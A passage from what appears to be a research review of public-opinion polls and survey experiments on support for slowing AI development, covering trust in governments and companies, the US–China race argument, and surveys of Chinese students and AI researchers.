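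Polls conflict on whether Americans think the United States or China is ahead in AI, which matters for the race argument. In the Public First poll, 51% of Americans said the United States was leading, 24% said China and 25% didn't know. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in late June, 18% of men and 7% of women called the United States more advanced, while 31% of men and 41% of women said China was. About half of Pew's respondents chose neither country, twice the share in the Public First poll, so the two polls probably offered different answer options. Many Americans seem to have no firm view, and some of them may name their own country when given few other options.

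Americans who think China is already ahead could reject a slowdown because it would widen the gap, or they could decide that the United States has no lead to protect and that only an agreement with China can limit the danger. Neither poll recorded which conclusion people drew.

### Trust in companies

The University of Melbourne's 47-country survey, run with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, provides the widest comparison of trust in companies. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies were more confident than people in advanced economies that industry would develop and use AI in the public interest. They were also more likely to think existing rules and safeguards were adequate. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

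The finding on safeguards is the most relevant to a slowdown, because people who think current rules are good enough have less reason to want one. But the finding comes from online panels, which in poorer countries attract the people who like AI most. Nigeria, for example, is among the six countries with the most consistently positive answers in the Melbourne survey, yet fewer than half of the Nigerians Pew interviewed face to face trusted their country to regulate AI. In Egypt, China and the Gulf states, some respondents may also have hesitated to call their government's rules inadequate.

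People in rich countries tend to distrust AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trust the makers of AI even less than the technology. In a Pew survey of 5,119 Americans in February 2026, 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. At least 26% must therefore have lacked confidence in both. Their distrust of companies gives these people a reason to want limits on AI, but they also have reason to doubt that the government could make limits work.

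The 67% is much higher than the 47% of Americans who told Pew in June 2025 that they had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI. Trust may have fallen in the eight months between the surveys, but the question's wording also changed from "the U.S.", which could include courts, states and universities, to the government.

### How trust could raise or lower support

Trust in government can either raise or lower support for slowing AI development. A teacher in Munich who trusts German officials might support a slowdown because she expects them to run it competently and end it when the danger has passed. Her brother, who trusts the same officials, might see no need for a slowdown because he assumes they would already have stepped in if AI were dangerous. If a survey finds no link between trust and support for a slowdown, these two effects could be cancelling each other out.

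Public trust may help a government either restrict a technology or introduce it, depending on which it wants to do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people who trust their government are more willing to accept environmental taxes and rules that cost them money. It also cites work from Singapore that links trust in the government's ability to regulate with acceptance of autonomous AI systems.

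Trust in companies is simpler than trust in governments. People who think AI companies put profit first have good reason to want the government to slow them down, unlike people who trust the companies to handle the dangers themselves. The same review describes research on fuel in which people who trusted the industry tended to oppose regulating it.

Distrust of foreign countries can make people more or less willing to slow AI development, depending on where they live. In a 2025 Pew survey, 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI and 76% did not. An American who expects China to race ahead or cheat on an agreement has a reason to oppose slowing down at home. In France, 21% trusted the United States and 17% trusted China. The leading AI companies are in those two countries, so a French person who distrusts both might welcome a slowdown that mainly restrained foreigners. Pew did not ask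 whether a country would keep a promise, so its results are only a rough guide to these attitudes. Someone could think that China regulates its own companies effectively but would break a treaty.

### Trust and support among individual Americans

To see which of these effects is stronger, researchers need to ask the same people about both trust and slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted through online panels between May and July 2023. They measured support for a slowdown by asking people to rate three statements about campaigns to slow AI development and government regulation that slows it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.79, somewhat in favor of slowing.

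The researchers estimated how support varied with each kind of trust, holding constant the other kinds of trust and respondents' age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. They then added perceived risk to the model, averaging answers on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. A coefficient of 0.23 means that when trust was one standard deviation higher, support was 0.23 standard deviations higher, or about 0.36 points on the seven-point scale.

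| Link with support for a slowdown | On its own | With other kinds of trust held constant | With perceived risk also held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05 | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Trust in government, one question | −0.28 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | +0.60 | – | +0.49 |

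Perceived risk had by far the strongest link to support for a slowdown. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with an increase of about 0.76 points on the support scale. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46%. The results for banning advanced AI were similar, with coefficients of 0.59 for perceived risk and 0.12 for trust in government, but trust in companies no longer made a clear difference once the model included risk.

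Americans who trusted governments more were less supportive of a slowdown on average (first column), because they also tended to trust companies and AI. The correlation between trust in governments and trust in companies was between 0.50 and 0.68, depending on the measure. But among people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI, those with more trust in government were more supportive (second column). A campaigner looking for supporters would need the first result, because it describes the people who trust governments as they are. The second estimates what trust in government adds by itself, which would matter to a campaigner who wants to know whether a more trustworthy regulator would win people over.

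The second result depends heavily on how trust is measured. The researchers' main measure averages one question about trusting governments with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules. A person can think Washington is able to restrain OpenAI without trusting it to do so. With the trust question alone, the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.09, so the result may mostly reflect the belief that regulation can work.

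The survey also cannot establish cause and effect. Perceived risk may make people want a slowdown, but people who already want one may also call AI dangerous to justify it. The links with trust in companies and in AI shrink by about half once perceived risk is held constant, which would happen if trust made people less afraid or if fear made them less trusting. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes with these data and would like similar surveys in other countries. The answers also date from 2023, when a different president was in office and AI was much weaker.

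### Why countries and individuals can differ

The results for individual Americans do not predict which countries will support a slowdown. In this invented example, people with more trust are more supportive than others in their own country, but countries with higher average trust are less supportive overall.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust their government | 30% | 70% |
| Support a slowdown, among those who trust it | 80% | 60% |
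| Support a slowdown, among those who don't | 60% | 40% |
| Support a slowdown, whole country | 66% | 54% |

In both countries, people who trust the government are 20 points more likely to support a slowdown. Yet support is 66% in Country A and only 54% in Country B, where trust is more common. If trust were the only difference between the countries, support in Country B would be 74%. Something else, such as more positive news about AI or stricter existing rules, lowers support there by 20 points, both among people who trust the government and among those who don't. If it lowered support by only eight points, both countries would be at 66%, and comparing them would suggest that trust has no effect.

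In Pew's 2025 results for Australia and Japan, people who were mainly concerned about AI were less likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly excited. The figures were 55% and 81% in Australia, and 32% and 52% in Japan. But a far larger share of people are concerned in Australia than in Japan, and overall trust is also higher there, at 65% compared with 41%. Comparing only the national figures would therefore wrongly suggest that concerned people are more trusting.

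Across all 25 countries, those where a larger share of people trust their own country tend to have a smaller share who are mainly concerned. The correlation is about −0.51, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But India and Greece account for much of it. Without them, the correlation weakens to about −0.35, which could be due to chance.

These figures concern worry about AI in daily life. The only recent international poll on a pause is Politico's, which covered six countries. Pew had found trust in one's own country ranging from 44% in the United States to 70% in Germany, yet support for a pause differed by at most three points between those two countries. This is weak evidence against an effect of trust. Even if trusting the government made a person 20 points more likely to support a pause, a 26-point difference in trust would change support by only about five points. Sampling error,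 or some other difference between Germans and Americans, could easily hide that.

### When trust follows the president

In the 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the same division in answers about the government in February 2026. Its title implies that Democrats had not been more skeptical before, and the obvious explanation for the change is that a Republican became president in January 2025. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey.

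Democrats trust the government less on AI than Republicans do, and in the September 2026 CBS News poll they were much more likely to want companies to slow down or stop. In the 2023 AIMS survey, liberals and conservatives hardly differed in their support for a slowdown. So the side that lost trust in the government may since have become relatively more supportive of slowing AI. That shift would fit the idea that trust makes people feel the risks are under control, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people support a slowdown mainly because they trust the government to run it.

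But party loyalty alone could produce the same pattern. Days before CBS News published its poll, Trump opposed a slowdown, which gave Republicans a reason to oppose it and Democrats a reason to favor it. The two surveys also used different questions and grouped people differently, one by ideology and the other by party.

Partisan trust also makes national comparisons unstable. If trust in a government depends mostly on who runs it, the share of Americans who trust their country could remain at its 2025 level of 44% after the next presidential election but consist of quite different people. A slowdown that relied on trust in one administration might lose its supporters when that administration left office.

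### What would test the effect of trust

A multi-country survey would need to ask the same people whether they trust their government, AI companies and foreign powers, how dangerous they think AI is, and whether they support a clearly described slowdown. Pew asks about trust but not about a slowdown, and the Politico poll asked about a pause. A survey that asked about both could at least show whether the American results hold elsewhere. It should ask separately whether a government can regulate AI and whether it would do so honestly, since the AIMS results suggest these two kinds of trust work differently.

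That would still leave the causes uncertain. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read that their own government would enforce the slowdown and others to read that an independent scientific body would. If people who distrust the government supported the second version much more than the first, trust in the enforcer would partly explain their views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, a study would need about 1,570 respondents for each version in each country, more than most international polls interview per country.

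Elections offer another test, because they change trust in government without changing AI. A pollster could interview the same French voters before and after the presidential election of April 2027. The winner's supporters should come to trust the government more, and the loser's supporters less. If trust makes people more receptive to a slowdown, support for one should rise among the winner's supporters and fall among the loser's. The test would work best if the candidates said little about AI during the campaign, because otherwise voters might adopt their preferred candidate's position.

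## Experiments that vary the argument or the question

A survey experiment can test whether an argument about China makes Americans less willing to slow AI development, because respondents are randomly assigned to read it or not. An ordinary poll can't show whether worry about China has that effect. Suppose half of 2,000 respondents, picked at random, read that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. The two halves will be alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, measured or not. If 55% of the people who read nothing support a slowdown and only 48% of those who read the argument do, the argument probably reduced support.

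Researchers can also randomize the policy instead of the argument. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two invented proposals whose features a computer selects at random. Thousands of these choices show how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey firm Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks in that area. The proposals varied in three ways:

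- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms
- **Level:** national or international

Across all seven countries, a proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Government authorship and international rules each added 2.9 points. When the two proposals in a pair had different purposes, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The 12.5-point figure understates this preference because it includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose.

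| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national | How often safety won when purposes differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | 68% |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* | 65% |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | 58% |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 | 53% |
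| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |

The middle three columns are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

Chinese respondents were the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, yet they had the weakest preference for safety. Many may want rules that help the industry grow as much as rules that protect people. Strong support for "regulation" in China is therefore poor evidence of support for caution.

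People who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly. People who wanted their country to work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules, while people who rejected such cooperation had almost no preference. Left-right ideology made little difference. But the computer assigned only the proposals at random, not people's fears or their views on sovereignty, so these results don't show that frightening people would make them choose safety.

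Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. They had not planned this comparison in advance, but the result fits the wider gap between elites and publics.

### No effect, or too few people

When a result could be due to chance, the effect may be close to zero, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect it. The confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, helps to distinguish between these possibilities. For Americans, the interval for the effect of international rather than national rules runs from −0.9 to +1.7 points. This is good evidence that moving AI rules to the international level would change American support very little, at least when the proposal doesn't name the other countries.

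The interval for China's preference for safety runs from −0.2 to +2.7 points, so the preference is small if it exists at all. India's interval runs from −0.2 to +6.2, more than twice as wide, although the two samples are almost the same size. Dynata's panel had few Indians with little education, and the weighting counted some people 17 times to compensate. By a common rule of thumb, the weighting left the Indian sample about as informative as a random sample of 300. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, and random clicking makes any preference look weaker. The overall results changed little when Lundgren and Tallberg kept only attentive respondents, but India's preference for safety could still be anything from negligible to moderate.

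*mikko s shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two experiments with 39 and 40 Americans. One asked participants to consider whom they would trust with sole control over superintelligent AI. The other asked participants to imagine being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither significantly changed attitudes toward international cooperation. But with about 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 44 percentage points or larger, which is far more than one short text is likely to produce. The results are therefore compatible with a useful effect, a harmful one or none.

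A similar scenario did seem to raise people's expectations of cooperation. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, another informal experiment, participants who read about a possible American strike put the chance of a robust mutual pause by the United States and China within 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group. Their estimates for three other kinds of cooperation were also higher, by five to nine points. The combined result was only just statistically significant, and the experiment measured what people expect rather than what they want. Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorized the strike.

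### Who should write and enforce the rules

A mutual slowdown would need an agreement between countries, and people care about who joins it. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a conjoint experiment with 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The hypothetical agreements covered 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries. They also varied in who led the drafting, how they would be enforced and which AI problem they addressed.

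The strongest preference was for broad participation. Respondents preferred the United Nations as leader to the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together, and they favored agreements with some means of enforcement. These results are encouraging for supporters of a mutual slowdown, since broad membership would leave fewer rivals free to continue development. They don't contradict the Chinese preference for national rules in the seven-country experiment, because Gallego and colleagues offered only international agreements. Respondents most favored agreements on user data, even though they most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their top concerns. The researchers could not explain the difference. Support for a treaty on data therefore shouldn't be taken as support for a treaty on frontier AI.

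*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by RAND, an American research organization, in March and April 2025. The survey did not randomly assign arguments, but it covered the same choice between national and shared control. On a scale up to ten, 78% rated the monitoring of the most capable AI systems at six or higher. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

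The same people wanted their country to lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher on a ten-point scale, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at six or higher. The desire to lead may be weaker than this suggests. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, though Pew offered worded answers instead of a ten-point scale.

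People can want America to lead in AI and still accept shared control of it. Sargent and colleagues found that people who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". For each extra point of concern about China, the odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above" were about 14% higher, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership hardly differed. The question limits what these results mean for policy, because a person who trusts a partnership to operate powerful AI may not want it to have the authority to stop American companies.

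### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of AI safety campaigns argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first (February 2024) recruited 3,000 Americans, the second (May 2024) 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June 2024) 4,800 Americans.

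Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

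The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. One result from the second experiment pointed toward distraction from immediate harms. The existential headlines lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was an increase of 0.11 points. Its confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight decrease but not one as large as 0.42.

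The finding of little or no distraction is well supported for individual Americans but less secure for Britons, who took part only in the second experiment. It also does not settle what happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that extinction stories could still affect funding, the choice of experts and the attention of regulators. A ministry with one AI team, for example, has to choose what the team works on, even if individuals can worry about two things at once.

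Another problem is that the control group read nothing, and reading five headlines on any AI topic might make the technology seem more powerful. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a design that avoids this problem. AI experts read one of three randomly assigned warnings about advanced technology or, as a baseline, a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI that did not mention existential risk. Any difference from the baseline would then come from the particular warning rather than from simply reading about AI.

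### The race argument

An American experiment published in 2019 came close to testing the race argument. As *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior national security official.
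- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. Many saw no conflict between the two policies, and agreement with one statement was almost unrelated to agreement with the other.

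Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. The article in favor of staying ahead changed little. This is weak evidence that the race argument fails to persuade, because the control group had also just read that a race was beginning, so the article could only reinforce that message. The effect of the Musk article is also somewhat uncertain. Three articles and two statements make six tests, and if no article had any effect, at least one test would still look significant about a quarter of the time.

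Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States between April and August 2024. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation, across subjects including privacy, misinformation, security and job losses. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries, and in most subject areas the cost argument lowered it the most. The race argument, that caution means losing ground to a rival, also describes a possible cost, so it could well have a similar effect.

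Support for regulation can also fall without any mention of costs or rivals. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly varied what 2,142 Americans read about AI and the environment. A positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI.

A majority could still support a slowdown even if the race argument reduces that support. Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most American voters chose stricter AI rules over keeping the lead when they had to pick one. But the poll had no comparison group that was asked about stricter rules alone, so it can't show how much mentioning China reduced support.

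Safety warnings might even make some people more supportive of racing to develop AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* reports a nine-country survey in which people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. A respondent in Taiwan who thinks AI is dangerous, for example, may want her own army to have it first. The survey finding is a correlation, so an experiment would be needed to test whether reading a warning increases support for military AI.

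These studies show that arguments about cost can reduce support for AI regulation. They do not show how much the race argument in particular reduces support for slowing frontier AI, because none of them compared support for a slowdown between people who had heard that argument and people who had not.

### The same message in different countries

Gallego and Kuo's results suggest that the same kinds of argument work in countries as different as China and Germany, though not in every country on every subject. In the seven-country experiment, most Britons and Germans already preferred safety over innovation, while Chinese respondents were split almost evenly. An appeal to put safety first could still work in China, because people without a firm preference may be easier to persuade than people who already agree.

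Measuring how an argument's effect differs between countries takes very large samples. Suppose a warning raises support for a slowdown by ten points in Japan and five in India. To have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point difference, researchers would need about 3,140 people in each of four groups, with and without the warning in each country. This is twice the group size needed to detect a five-point effect within one country. Samples this large are feasible, since Gallego and colleagues reached an average of about 7,500 people per country. With smaller samples, researchers can easily find a significant effect in only one of two countries even when the true effect is the same in both.

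The effect of a warning about AI may depend as much on who gives it as on what it says. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and their rival least. A warning from an American official might therefore have little effect in Shanghai, even if the same words from a Chinese scientist would persuade people there. The 2019 experiment can't show whether Musk was a better messenger than Hawking, because their articles also differed in content. A proper test would keep the wording the same and change only the speaker's name and nationality.

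### Counter-messages, lasting effects and free answers

People who read a warning about losing control of AI may later hear a politician argue that their country is in a race with China. An experiment could test the combined effect with four groups, one reading the warning, one the race argument, one both and one neither. Comparing the group that read both with the group that read only the warning would show whether the race argument cancels the warning's effect. Running the experiment in several countries would show whether this happens mainly in the leading AI powers. Researchers could also vary the order, since the last argument people read may have the most influence.

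These experiments also measured opinions in the same sitting in which people read the message. An effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale could vanish within a week, or grow if news coverage keeps repeating the message. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people a month later without reminding them of what they had read. This follow-up would add to the cost, and dropout would add uncertainty because the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

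Chinese respondents may sincerely prefer government control and national rules, but these are also the safest answers to give, and random assignment doesn't make people answer honestly. A conjoint experiment gives respondents some protection, because choosing one proposal over another doesn't reveal which feature decided the choice. A direct question about whether the government should halt a technology it promotes would protect them much less, and a local survey firm might refuse to ask it. The multi-country experiments also left out Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where people may be no freer to answer than in China.

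## Surveys of AI researchers, students and officials

Officials, AI researchers and company staff are harder to survey than the general public because most ignore invitations. Students at leading universities are easier to reach, and many will later hold senior posts.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li recruited the students through Treehole, online platforms open only to each university's current students, and paid each one 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. The students chose whether to take part, so the sample is not random.

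The survey asked students whether they would support pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months. Of those surveyed, 35% agreed, 43% disagreed, and 21% were neutral or unsure. Some students may have objected that a pause would preserve the lead American companies held in 2024. Fear that rivals would continue development doesn't easily explain the opposition, since the pause would have applied everywhere.

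Of the students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Sixty-one percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

Corvino and Li compare the 35% with two American polls from 2023. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research organization Rethink Priorities found 51%. The polls also differed in whom they asked, what they asked and when, so the gap of 16 to 26 points may not come only from a difference between countries.

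Students at an elite university may be less receptive to concerns about AI risk than other people in the same country. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% of whom agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement. That 30-point gap is wider than the gap between the Chinese students and American adults. Both American figures are for a statement about risk rather than a pause, so they can't be used to correct the Chinese figure, but they do mean that nationality may not be the main reason the Chinese students and American adults differ.

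The wording probably mattered too. Rethink Priorities told people that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. It found seven to ten points less support than YouGov, perhaps partly for that reason. The Chinese question, as Corvino and Li print it, mentions neither the letter nor its signatories. The students also answered about a year after the letter was in the news.

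In another Chinese survey, by the Center for Long-term AI, a research organization in Beijing, 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported one on all research into large models, according to Corvino and Li. If respondents could pick only one answer, a total of 33% wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. Support for a pause was therefore probably lower in China than in the United States in 2023 and 2024, but 16 to 26 points is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

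On other questions, the students were less worried than Americans in some respects and more worried in others. Only 17% of the students thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, whereas 44% of Americans in the YouGov poll called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. But 72% of American adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives, compared with 49% of the students. Both groups ranked AI last in a list of possible causes of human extinction.

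Fear of the authorities may have affected some answers, since students had to give a WeChat ID to be paid. Corvino and Li regard the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as the most political, and the answers to both matched the government's position. But 27% of the students ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the top risk, more than chose any other. That isn't an obvious choice for students trying to please a government that runs an extensive surveillance system.

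All these answers date from April 2024. Chinese students who have since used much more capable models might answer differently.

### AI researchers who studied in Asia

The regional pattern among AI researchers is partly the reverse of the one among the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals the year before. Respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers educated in Asia also expected it sooner than those educated in North America.

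Researchers educated in Asia also gave a higher median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. But they were slightly more hopeful on a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines.

| Median answer | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | 10% | 5% |
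| Chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of an outcome that is good on balance | 30% | 25% |
| Chance of an outcome that is bad on balance | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

The first and last rows seem to conflict, possibly because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 of every 100 researchers in one group answered 5% or less, compared with 49 in another, and everyone else answered 10% or more, the medians could be 5% and 10%, although only two people in 100 differed. The doubled median is therefore weak evidence that researchers from Asia are more afraid of extinction. It is better evidence that they are not much less afraid, as polls of the Asian public might have suggested they would be.

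"Asia" is also a broad category. It includes people who studied in India and South Korea as well as China, wherever they now work, so a Tsinghua graduate at a laboratory in California counts as Asian in these results.

People closer to AI research in China seem more skeptical. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether AI could improve itself fast enough to cause explosive progress. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think this is possible, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Interviewees described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, which one PhD student contrasted with the mindset in Silicon Valley. These are a few people's impressions of their colleagues, and the paper calls its international comparison speculative. But according to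 Corvino and Li, the Center for Long-term AI also found that most of the Chinese students and scholars it surveyed in AI-related fields did not expect "strong AI" before 2050.

Both kinds of evidence could be right. Chinese researchers who publish at international conferences, and perhaps work abroad, may expect faster progress than those who build products at home. Familiarity with AI safety may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about the subject were also the least concerned about catastrophe. An apparent difference in national outlook could therefore arise simply because researchers in one country have heard fewer of the arguments.

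### Safety research and the preferred pace

In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Researchers did not agree as widely about how fast AI should progress when Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of AI researchers |
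|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The survey reports these answers for all respondents together, so the regions can't be compared. The question is still useful because it asked respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the argument that slowing down would let rivals get ahead. Even so, only 35% preferred slower progress. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, so some researchers must have seen a substantial danger without wanting a slowdown. They may have doubted that extra time would be used well, or thought the benefits were worth the risk.

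### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about catastrophe would not be especially drawn to it. Respondents also received $50. Those who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample, so the result is unlikely to come from worried researchers being more willing to respond.

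Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. They made up about 39% of the forecast respondents whose region is listed, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46%. Given the 11-year difference in forecasts, this correction would make the overall forecast date less than a year earlier.

A survey from University College London (UCL), reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is larger but had a lower response rate. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but the final data include only 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questionnaire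 was available only in English.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is far more likely. False information also ranked first in the 2023 survey, where 86% of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

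AI Impacts, which ran one survey, works on existential risk, and the UCL researchers who ran the other criticize the AI safety field for concentrating on it. Each group asked the kind of question that suited its interest. AI Impacts asked about probabilities, and the UCL researchers asked what respondents worried about most. A government adviser who wants to know how seriously researchers take the danger should read both surveys.

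The UCL answers also provide little evidence of national differences. O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents by gender, employer and several attitudes, and found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere. With roughly 300 respondents in China, they could also roughly compare that country with others, but only for Chinese researchers willing to answer in English.

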